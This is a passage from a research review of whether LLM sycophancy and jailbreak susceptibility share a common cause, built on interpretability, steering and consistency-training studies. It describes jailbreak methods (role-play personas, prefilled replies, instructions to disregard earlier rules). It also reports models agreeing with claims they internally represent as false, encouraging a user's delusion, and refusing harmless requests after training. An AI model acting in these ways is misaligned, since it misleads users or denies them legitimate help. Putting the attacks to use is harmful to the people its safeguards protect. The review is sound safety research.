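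*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that sycophantic and factual agreement occupied fairly distinct regions of activation space, overlapping about half as much as randomly divided examples did. But the direction used to steer sycophancy lay about equally in both regions, so steering against sycophancy could also make a model less willing to agree with users who are right.

The shared signal in the early layers is consistent with a single cause for both kinds of agreement. Praise is harder to reconcile with the common-root hypothesis, because it is an obvious way to please someone and a single tendency to please should link it to sycophantic agreement. However, the researchers made their examples of praise by adding compliments to existing replies, so the praise direction may partly reflect complimentary wording rather than a reason for giving compliments.

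### Looking before the model replies

The probes in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* read the activations at the end of the model's reply. By then the model has already apologized or kept its answer, so a probe may detect what the model wrote rather than why. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Adil (2026) instead read the activations just before the reply. After the user pushed back, Qwen2.5-1.5B switched from a correct trivia answer to a wrong one in 42% of cases, and Llama-3.2-1B did so in 43%.

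In a pilot with Qwen, a candidate direction for giving way separated the two outcomes with an AUC of only 0.53, close to chance, on questions that had not been used to find it. The AUC was 0.81 on the examples used to find the direction, but each activation contained 1,536 numbers and there were only 52 examples, so some direction would have separated almost any two groups.

With more data, the best results were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, well below the 0.70 minimum that Aamir and Adil had set in advance for a useful direction. The Llama result was no better than the result with shuffled labels. As a check, they used the same method to detect whether the user had pushed back at all, and it worked perfectly in both models. These models might still represent sycophancy in a more complicated way or elsewhere in the network, and larger models may differ.

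The two models also differed in which kind of pressure worked best. Qwen gave way in 50% of cases when the user only expressed doubt and in 38% when the user said the answer was upsetting. For Llama, the figures were 38% and 52%. A general tendency to please would fit Llama's results better than Qwen's, because the upset user gave the stronger sign of wanting a different answer.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike et al., 2026) found that sycophancy was much easier to detect than to control. In Gemma-3-4B, a probe on the residual stream detected it with 99.6% accuracy, but steering with such probes hardly changed how often the model dropped a correct answer (from 40.7% to 41.2%).

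Steering worked better when applied to a few attention heads, which move information between parts of the text. It lowered the rate to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. Some of Llama's improvement may come from simply disturbing the heads, since random changes to them also lowered its rate, to 42.7%.

When the models gave their second answers, these heads attended particularly to the user's disagreement and the model's own apology. Genadi and colleagues suggest that steering stops the model from giving the pushback too much weight. This is equally consistent with the common-root hypothesis, because disagreement shows what the user wants to hear, and with cue sensitivity, because the disagreement also contains a cue against the original answer. Attributing the same doubt to a third party would help distinguish the two explanations.

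### Recognizing a problem and acting on it

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues that models that agree with a false claim have detected the error and agree anyway, rather than failing to detect it. In 12 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how differently they responded to true and false statements, then ranked them again using prompts in which a user stated a right or wrong opinion about a trivia answer. A median of 67% of the top heads were the same in both rankings.

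Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging facts barely changed (69% to 70%). These heads therefore seem to help the model avoid agreeing with a mistaken user. Pandey also told seven of the models to lie, and the heads important for this lying had a median overlap of 36% with those for sycophancy. In the two models where Pandey traced individual connections in most detail, the connections had very similar effects across sycophancy, false statements and instructed lying.

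Sycophancy and lying probably share a signal that something is false, which doesn't establish that sycophancy is a form of lying. Pandey's "sycophancy" direction comes from the difference between prompts with wrong and right user opinions, so it should mainly capture whether the user is wrong. Removing it from Gemma-2-27B raised sycophantic agreement from 10.5% to 100%. If the direction had represented an urge to agree, removing it should have lowered agreement.

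That signal seems to survive training against sycophancy. Llama-3.3-70B was sycophantic in 3.5% of cases, compared with 39% for Llama-3.1-70B, which has the same base model. The number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. The newer training appears to have changed how the model responds to an error more than its ability to detect one.

For opinions, which have no correct answer, the models used some of the same heads, but those heads wrote information along a nearly unrelated direction. Genadi and colleagues also found little alignment between the directions for truthfulness and sycophancy. Steering Gemma-3-4B toward truthfulness made its answers more accurate but didn't make it less likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure. These results can be consistent with Pandey's because one head can carry different information in different tasks.

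A similar gap exists between recognizing harm and refusing. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu cite a 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues whose title states that language models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. This agrees with HARC, the Llama-3.1-8B study mentioned earlier. A model could grant a request it represents as harmful, much as it can agree with a claim it represents as false.

This parallel fits the "satisfying" half of the common-root hypothesis, since in both cases something overrides a warning inside the model. It doesn't show that the same thing overrides both warnings. A false context may also work differently, by preventing the harm signal from appearing. Checking whether Pandey's heads also affect refusal would be a simple test of how much the two behaviors share.

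### Comparing refusal and sycophancy directly

The most direct test is to change one behavior inside a model and measure the other. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that when researchers steered a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model toward sycophancy, it still refused most plain harmful requests. But a jailbreak that dictates how the reply begins became more effective, as did one that forbids the usual language of refusal. The researchers link such effects to steering vectors that point partly away from the refusal direction.

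The common-root hypothesis predicts this pattern, in which sycophancy weakens resistance to jailbreaks more than it weakens ordinary refusal. But these jailbreaks restrict the wording of the reply and make no false claim about the user's purpose. The effect also may not be specific to sycophancy. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), steering left refusal of ordinary harmful requests mostly intact but made all four models easier to jailbreak. Robustness to jailbreaks fell by 35–55% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and by 8–16% in a smaller one.

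The reverse test has a similar weakness. *SteeringSafety* (2025) found that suppressing refusal significantly worsened sycophancy but also affected nearly every other behavior measured, although the effects on bias and moral judgment varied a lot between models. The refusal direction may be connected to sycophancy in particular, or removing it may disturb the assistant's behavior in general.

Wang and colleagues found that training with an added sycophancy direction had little effect on direct refusal. They also applied the direction in reverse, which made the models more sycophantic but hardly changed how often they refused. Plain requests showed little effect, as with the steered Qwen model, so a fair test has to include disguised requests. None of these experiments isolates jailbreaks that rely on a false context.

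Comparing the refusal and sycophancy directions would not be enough to tell whether they share a cause, because even directions at right angles could have the same earlier cause. If the directions were opposed, pushing a model along the sycophancy direction would directly weaken refusal, whether or not sycophancy and refusal ever change together in normal use.

### The assistant's character as a rival root

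Both failures might instead depend on what sort of character the model is playing. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way to measure and change a model's character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method automatically finds a direction for a trait from only a plain-English description, again by subtracting averages. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used this method for one of their sycophancy directions.

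In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. The models' activations varied most between characters along an axis with the ordinary helpful assistant near one end. They defined the Assistant Axis as a model's average activation as the default assistant minus its average activation as the other characters.

They then tried jailbreaks that give the model a character likely to comply with harmful requests. These count as context-based because they change who appears to be speaking, though the false information is about the assistant rather than the user. The jailbreaks succeeded 65–89% of the time, while the same questions without a character got harmful replies at most 4.5% of the time. Steering toward the assistant end made harmful replies much less common, mostly because the models redirected the conversation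 to something harmless instead of refusing.

A gentler intervention, activation capping, changes the activations only when the model moves too far from its usual character:

h ← h − v · min(v · h − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis and τ is the lowest position allowed along it. If the model falls below τ, the formula moves it back to τ; otherwise, the formula changes nothing. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability.

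The best evidence that the same axis affects sycophancy comes from a few long conversations. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen3-32B was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. The model drifted away from the assistant end of the axis and told the user they were not losing touch with reality. With capping, it answered more cautiously and stopped encouraging the delusion. Capping thus helped with both a jailbreak and a form of social sycophancy, but Lu and colleagues did not measure how often it reduces sycophancy.

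An explanation based on the assistant's character partly overlaps with one based on the user. Emotional disclosures and questions about the model's inner life tended to move models away from the assistant end, and the latest user message predicted where the next reply would fall. A model might infer something about the user, change character in response, and then flatter or comply. It might also change character because the text resembles a certain kind of scene, without representing what the user wants.

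Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, tested the effect of character on sycophancy more systematically. They steered two models with Lu and colleagues' vectors for a skeptic, a judge and a devil's advocate, using philosophical questions where the user had stated an opinion. They then compared the effects of these vectors with that of a vector made to control sycophancy. On average, the three character vectors achieved 68% of that vector's effect in Gemma-2-27B and 98% in Qwen3-32B, measured by how strongly the model preferred the answer matching the user's opinion.

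Those percentages somewhat overstate how well the character vectors reduce sycophancy. The judge vector had 86% of the sycophancy vector's effect on Qwen's preference, but it lowered the share of sycophantic answers by only 4.4 percentage points, compared with 20.9 for the sycophancy vector. Random vectors also had a sizable average effect on Qwen. The Gemma results are more convincing because random vectors had little effect and the skeptic vector lowered the share of sycophantic answers by 9.6 points, slightly more than the sycophancy vector did.

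The character vectors were nearly at right angles to the sycophancy vector, so there is more than one way to reduce sycophancy by steering. A character's name did not reliably predict its effect. Steering toward agreeable characters such as a peacekeeper did not consistently increase sycophancy. Steering toward a scientist reduced it in Gemma, but in Qwen, steering away from the scientist reduced it.

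Kelkar and colleagues also steered models along the Assistant Axis, which reduced sycophancy in both models, but they do not say in which direction they steered. If they steered toward the assistant end, the same change makes models less sycophantic and harder to jailbreak, and the assistant's character would be a serious candidate for a common root. If they steered away from it, they reduced sycophancy with a change that slightly increased jailbreak success in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

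Shah and colleagues found that small models were usually less sycophantic when playing a character than when answering as the ordinary assistant. This suggests that moving away from the assistant character reduces sycophancy, while the delusional conversation suggests the opposite. Perhaps the default assistant agrees too readily in short exchanges about opinions, and the model shifts into a different character in long emotional ones.

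*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) describes a way for a model's character to influence refusal. One of its persona vectors points partly away from the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model. The Assistant Axis is almost unrelated to the refusal direction, at −0.12 and −0.06. This fits Lu and colleagues' observation that models steered toward the assistant usually gave a harmless answer instead of refusing. Measuring only refusals could therefore miss much of the effect of character on jailbreaks.

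To test whether character is a common root, researchers could steer one model in both directions along the Assistant Axis and measure sycophancy and harmful replies to disguised requests at each step. If steering in one direction reduced both failures, character could explain some of what the common-root hypothesis attributes to the user model. If it reduced one but increased the other, making a model more like the standard assistant would protect it from jailbreaks but make it more sycophantic.

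## Whether remedies for one failure work on the other

If sycophancy and jailbreak susceptibility have a common root, a remedy for one should also help with the other. Steering along the Assistant Axis is one of several possible remedies for both.

### Three meanings of a shared remedy

Two kinds of result can support the claim that a remedy works on both failures without showing that the failures are connected. In the first, researchers use the same method to train one model against sycophancy and another against jailbreaks, and it works on each. This shows only that the method is versatile. In the second, researchers train a single model against both failures at once and both improve, as with Tan and colleagues' balanced training, which covered knowledge and safety questions together.

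The third possibility is transfer, where training against one failure also reduces the other, which the training never addressed. Of the three results, only transfer bears on the hypothesis, because it implies that the model learned something general. Even transfer can mislead, because the general lesson might be to refuse more often or to ignore most of what users say. The effect of Keough's short instruction to the Gemini models may only have looked like transfer, because some of the harmful prompts were also requests for agreement.

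### Clean and wrapped prompts

Irpan and colleagues designed consistency training to address both failures. It pairs a clean prompt, which contains only a question or request, with a wrapped prompt, which adds something that might sway the model, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer or a character for the model to play. If the model responds well to the clean prompt, that response can serve as the training target for the wrapped one, so nobody has to write new answers.

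The researchers compared two versions. One of them, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, trains the model's output. The model answers the clean prompts, and supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to give the same answers to the wrapped prompts.

Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's activations as it reads the prompt. It minimizes

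L = E_{t,l} [ ‖ h_θ,t,l(wrapped) − h_θ₀,t,l(clean) ‖² ]

where h is the activation at position t in the text and layer l, θ stands for the weights during training, and θ₀ for the weights before it. The clean activations stay fixed, so training pulls the wrapped activations toward them and never the reverse. Matching every position made training unstable, so the researchers matched only the stretch of text with which both prompts end. When a jailbreak adds its text after the request, very little is left to match.

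Before training anything, the researchers tested whether matching activations could work. They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on clean multiple-choice questions. They then ran versions of the questions that included a user's wrong suggestion, replacing the activations at every layer and prompt position with the recorded ones. The model avoided the wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the patch. Patching a single middle layer raised the rate only to 65%.

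So most of this model's factual sycophancy disappears if it processes the prompt as though the user had expressed no opinion. The test can't show whether the part of those activations that causes the sycophancy represents the user's wishes or just the suggested answer, because the patch removes both.

### What consistency training achieved

For sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues trained on questions where the user preferred a wrong answer and tested on a different set, MMLU. For jailbreaks, they trained each model on 830 to 1,330 wrapped requests that it had granted but had refused when clean. The table shows how often each model avoided sycophancy and how often attacks on it succeeded on ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests to which they added jailbreaks. The sycophancy and jailbreak columns come from separately trained models.

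| Model | Sycophancy avoided: before / ACT / BCT | Attack success: before / ACT / BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% / 64.0% / 61.7% | 54.4% / 16.9% / 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% / 82.4% / 80.0% | 71.3% / 13.5% / 3.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% / 73.3% / 74.0% | 88.8% / 72.4% / 33.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% / 80.1% / 79.5% | 76.4% / 56.3% / 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% / 86.7% / 89.2% | 67.8% / 52.2% / 2.9% |

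The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally well, but BCT worked much better against jailbreaks, especially in the newer models. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT lowered the average attack success rate across ClearHarm and a second jailbreak test from 57.5% to 38.1%, while BCT lowered it to 5.7%. Combining them worked no better than BCT alone.

This gap could come from a limit of ACT rather than a difference in how sycophancy and jailbreaks work inside the model, because ACT has less text to match when a jailbreak adds words at the end. The jailbreaks were also of several kinds. Some gave the model a role to play, which counts as a false context, while others added adversarial strings or hid the request in a long list of harmless ones.

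Direct preference optimization gave a sharper contrast. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash to prefer its clean answers to its wrapped ones cut attack success on ClearHarm to 3.5%, but the model trained the same way against sycophancy avoided it only 73% of the time, down from 86%. The method worked very well against sycophancy in Gemma 2 2B, however, so the worse result in Gemini may be specific to that model or its settings.

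ACT and BCT also seem to change models in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the activations for the two prompts further apart while reducing sycophancy, and ACT hardly changed how likely the model was to produce the target text. Since two different internal changes can reduce sycophancy by the same amount, a remedy's success is weak evidence of what caused the failure.

Irpan and colleagues never tested whether models trained to resist sycophancy also resist jailbreaks, or whether models trained to resist jailbreaks are less sycophantic. Their extra tests of the jailbreak-trained models measured general knowledge. The paper therefore shows that the same method can reduce each failure when a model is trained against that failure, which is the weakest of the three results.

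### What the training costs

BCT made Gemini 2.5 Flash refuse more harmless requests. On two sets of requests that look harmful but aren't, it answered 75.5% on average, compared with about 94% before training and 88.3% after ACT. Ordinary users rarely send such requests, and some milder BCT settings caused fewer of these refusals, though they also reduced jailbreaks less. The effect was smaller on Gemma 3 27B, which answered the same share of one set as before and 89.4% of the other, down from 97.1%.

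A less visible risk is that the model will reject users who are right. In the sycophancy training, the user always preferred a wrong answer, so a model could do well by ignoring users' opinions. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that models might learn to ignore too much, but they didn't measure how the trained models respond to correct suggestions. A model that Tan and colleagues trained only to resist persuasion did come to reject most valid corrections.

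A model that has learned to respond as if users had not explained their requests could also disregard relevant information from honest users, such as a nurse's explanation of why she is asking about overdoses.

The success of consistency training fits both cue sensitivity and the common-root hypothesis, since the added text is also where the model learns what the user supposedly wants. To tell the two apart, researchers could train a model to ignore only cues that have nothing to do with the user, such as distracting facts, and then test it on prompts containing users' opinions or false contexts. Cue sensitivity predicts that this training would help with both. If it helped with neither, information about the user would seem to have an effect beyond the model's general sensitivity to cues.

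### Training on one failure and testing the other

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) later developed two more versions of consistency training. One matches how the model distributes its attention over the text, and the other matches activations inside the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process each position separately. They then took versions of Gemma 3 27B trained against one failure and tested them on others.

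| Training | Sycophancy, relative to the original | ClearHarm attack success | Extra compliance from prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Against sycophancy (feed-forward matching) | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Against jailbreaks (BCT) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

The sycophancy measure is how much more often the model picks a wrong answer when the prompt pushes it toward that answer. The last column shows how much more often the model complies when someone else has written the beginning of its reply.

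Training against jailbreaks apparently removed more than half of the model's sycophancy without using any sycophancy prompts, but it didn't reduce jailbreaks. Attack success went from 49% to 51% on ClearHarm, from 34% to 33% on a second test and from 29% to 37% on a third. The drop in sycophancy alone would fit the common-root hypothesis, but repairing a weakness common to both failures should have made jailbreaks less successful too, so something else must have reduced the sycophancy.

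Training against sycophancy barely changed results on ClearHarm. It did make prefill attacks less effective, but a prefill contains no claim about who the user is or what the user wants, so a better user model probably doesn't explain the improvement. Gautam and colleagues suggest that sycophancy and prefill both involve a confident but misleading context, which is closer to cue sensitivity than to the common-root hypothesis.

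The numbers also have problems. In the paper's detailed results, training against sycophancy lowered this model's raw score from 0.267 to 0.039, a ratio of about 0.15. The cross-failure table gives 0.04, which looks like the raw score rather than the ratio. If the 0.42 is also a raw score, the jailbreak training made the model more sycophantic, though the paper describes it as an improvement. For a third kind of training, the paper calls the same 0.87 an attack success rate in one place and a refusal rate in another, so it isn't clear whether that training made the model much less safe or much safer.

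Even if the 0.42 is right, fine-tuning of any kind might have produced some of the change, and the cross-failure comparison has no control for this. In another part of the study, Gautam and colleagues trained the same model on ordinary instructions, with no consistency target. Refusals on ClearHarm rose from 49% to 65%. The effect on sycophancy depended on the test. Resistance to misleading suggestions rose from 65% to 74% on a multiple-choice test, partly because the model more often gave an answer the scoring program could read, but agreement with users rose from 91% to 95% on a different sycophancy test.

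A fairer test would start from a model whose jailbreak training had worked. Attention matching cut ClearHarm attack success in the same model from 49% to 24%, but the cross-failure comparison did not include it. BCT reduced jailbreaks in Gemma 3 27B very effectively in Irpan and colleagues' experiments. Testing that model for sycophancy would take little work.

The same team studied how jailbreaks affect attention in three small models. Jailbreak text drew attention away from the harmful request, but by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused. A simple version of cue sensitivity, in which the added text only distracts the model from the request, therefore doesn't explain why some jailbreaks succeed and others don't.

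### Making a model more or less sycophantic

The main evidence on whether reducing sycophancy improves refusal comes from the experiment in which Wang and colleagues added a sycophancy direction while training models on sycophantic replies. The three models became less sycophantic, but their refusal of plain requests improved little. Adding random directions sometimes improved refusal as much or more, so the small gains may not have come from the reduction in sycophancy.

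When the user pressed the model to comply, the effects were much larger. Ordinary training on sycophantic replies lowered refusals by 8 points in the smallest model, 25 in the middle one and 28 in the largest. Training with the added direction then raised refusals by 18, 15 and 26 points, so the smallest model refused more often than it had before any training.

This is some of the better evidence for the "satisfying" half of the hypothesis. But the pressure combined emotional appeals with an explicit instruction not to refuse, so the models may simply have become more obedient. If the sycophantic training replies included answers to harmful requests, some of the loss came from direct training in compliance rather than from transfer.

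The recovery is less certain than the loss because Wang and colleagues describe the revised training settings behind it as exploratory, and the main comparison under pressure doesn't include random directions as a control. That control would have been useful because, at high strengths, random directions reduced sycophancy in the largest model as much as the chosen direction did.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) used the same general approach on three other models. After training on sycophantic data without steering, the models were almost always sycophantic. The table shows how sycophantic they were after training with the strongest steering, and how that steering changed their responses to harmful requests on two benchmarks.

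| Model | Sycophancy score with steering | HarmBench attack success | Unsafe XSTest requests granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 8.2% → 11.9% | 8.5% → 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 20% → 14% | Slight rise |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76% | 48% → 48% | 42% → 59% |

The benchmarks give conflicting results for every model, so a study that used only one benchmark could have reported that reducing sycophancy makes models safer or that it makes them less safe. Llama had by far the largest reduction in sycophancy and was the only model that did worse on HarmBench. With three models and one run at each setting, such small changes may well be noise.

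The same study repeated the procedure for hallucination, or making things up. Attack success on HarmBench fell from 61% to 22% in Llama, from 72% to 4% in the smaller Qwen model and from 91% to 6% in the larger one, even though the models still hallucinated most of the time. Training on the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusal, and the steering may have prevented this. But hallucination has no obvious connection to pleasing people, so such a large side effect on refusal makes it hard to treat the much smaller effect from sycophancy as a sign of a common root.

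### Side effects of steering for helpfulness

Developers sometimes want the opposite remedy, one that makes a model refuse fewer harmless requests. *Steering Externalities* (2026) tested how steering models to comply more with harmless prompts affects safety. The steering worked, but it also raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B granted from 2% to 38.5%, without any jailbreak.

This may not be evidence of a general tendency to satisfy users, because the same study also steered models only to format their replies as JSON, a standard layout for data, and harmful compliance in Llama-2-7B rose from 0% to 11.5%. A preference for a data format has nothing to do with pleasing anyone. The effect is smaller, though, and the figures come from different models.

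*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* offers an explanation that doesn't depend on which trait a steering vector is meant to represent. It compared vectors for traits including sycophancy, openness and willingness to coordinate with other AIs. In five of the six models, a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction explained 85–91% of the variation in how much steering with it changed the success of a jailbreak that dictates how the reply begins. The vector for coordination with other AIs, unlike the sycophancy vector, points partly toward refusal, and steering along it made jailbreaks less successful.

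The researchers then removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction. In the five larger models, this reduced the vectors' effect on jailbreaks by about 15–25% on average, so the overlap causes only part of the effect. Refusal may involve more than one direction, or later layers may restore the removed part.

Sycophancy and refusal may overlap because refusing someone is an obvious way to displease them, as a defender of the common-root hypothesis could argue. The overlap alone can't establish this explanation, because vectors for traits unrelated to pleasing people also overlap with refusal.

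Steering vectors that point toward refusal also tend to make models refuse harmless requests. In the Qwen models, for example, steering toward opposition to LGBTQ rights sharply increased false refusals. Subtracting a sycophancy vector pushes a model slightly toward refusal, so it could appear to fix jailbreak susceptibility just by making the model refuse more often. Any claim that a steering remedy for one failure works on the other therefore needs a measure of over-refusal.

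A similar caution applies to the finding in *SteeringSafety* that suppressing refusal worsens sycophancy. Steering in that benchmark disturbed social behaviors in general, including brand bias and encouraging users to keep chatting, much more than it disturbed reasoning. Sycophancy may therefore be easy to disturb by steering in almost any direction.

### Judging the purpose of a request

Consistency training teaches a model to ignore what surrounds a request. Intention analysis does nearly the opposite by having the model examine the whole prompt for its real purpose. *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (2024) introduced a version that needs no training. The model first receives an instruction to identify the essential intention behind a prompt, with attention to safety, ethics and the law. It then receives its analysis back, with a second instruction to keep that intention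 in mind and respond in line with its policies.

The weakness is that the model has to read the jailbreak to analyze it. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) tested a one-step version on Qwen-2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. That version did about as well as other defenses, or slightly better, on simpler attacks, but poorly on elaborate ones that assign the model a role or tell it to disregard earlier instructions. Such prompts can override the request for an analysis along with the model's other instructions.

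Yeo and colleagues reduced this problem by training models to write down a request's intent. Both kinds of intention analysis correct the model's inference about intent without changing the reward for pleasing users, so they are better than consistency training for testing whether user-intent modeling is the common root.

Models fall for fewer jailbreaks when they first work out what a request is for, so errors about purpose were probably causing some of the failures. This supports the half of the hypothesis that concerns jailbreaks. But the improvement might instead come from an instruction to think about safety and the law, which could make a model more cautious whatever it concludes about intent. To test this, researchers could ask the model, as a control, for an equally long analysis of the request's safety that doesn't mention the user's purpose.

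Researchers built these methods as jailbreak defenses, and their effect on sycophancy seems to be untested. Two results suggest it could be substantial. Cheng and colleagues made models less sycophantic by steering the models' assumptions about users, and Wu and colleagues found that a prompt about speakers' motives improved models' judgments of paid recommendations.

The hypothesis, though, predicts that sycophancy would fall only for users who want a frank opinion, because others want reassurance. To test this, researchers could take a model trained to infer harmful intent and ask it for feedback on behalf of two groups of users, one that wants comfort and one that wants a frank opinion. If the training reduced flattery only for the second group, better inference would have transferred from jailbreaks to sycophancy. If it reduced flattery for both groups, the model would probably have become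 colder or more critical in general. If it changed flattery for neither group, that would suggest that models infer harmful intent and emotional needs separately.

### Judging the answer instead of the user

OpenAI's safe-completion training relies as little as possible on judging the user's purpose. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, the model first learns from examples to reason about OpenAI's written policies. Reinforcement learning then penalizes unsafe content in proportion to its severity and rewards both direct help and indirect help, such as partial answers that omit the dangerous details. This training made unsafe answers rarer and the remaining ones less severe.

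*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in post-training research from bare refusals toward responses that explain the problem and suggest a safer alternative. Such responses also make over-refusal less harmful, because a person with an innocent reason for asking still gets something useful when the model withholds part of the answer.

Such training could make false contexts less effective without changing how the model infers users' intent.

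So the common-root hypothesis gives little reason to expect safe-completion training to reduce sycophancy. A flattering reply to a mediocre poem is safe, and a reward for helpfulness might favor it. GPT-5's lower sycophancy isn't evidence that this training helps, because OpenAI had also been working directly to reduce sycophancy since the GPT-4o update.

For sycophancy, the equivalent of this remedy would be to score replies for accuracy and frankness, regardless of what the user hoped to hear. This training could reduce sycophancy without changing the model's picture of its users. If each remedy worked on the failure it was trained on, that would therefore show only that developers can make replies depend less on that picture.

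Yuan and colleagues' controlled comparison of safe-completion training with refusal training could be used to test transfer by measuring sycophancy in both models. This would show whether learning to judge a response by its content carries over to questions where safety isn't at stake. If the safe-completion model also kept its correct answers more often when challenged, without rejecting more valid corrections, it would have learned something broader than a rule about dangerous content. If it was equally sycophantic but less vulnerable to false context, that would be evidence that developers can fix one failure without affecting the other.
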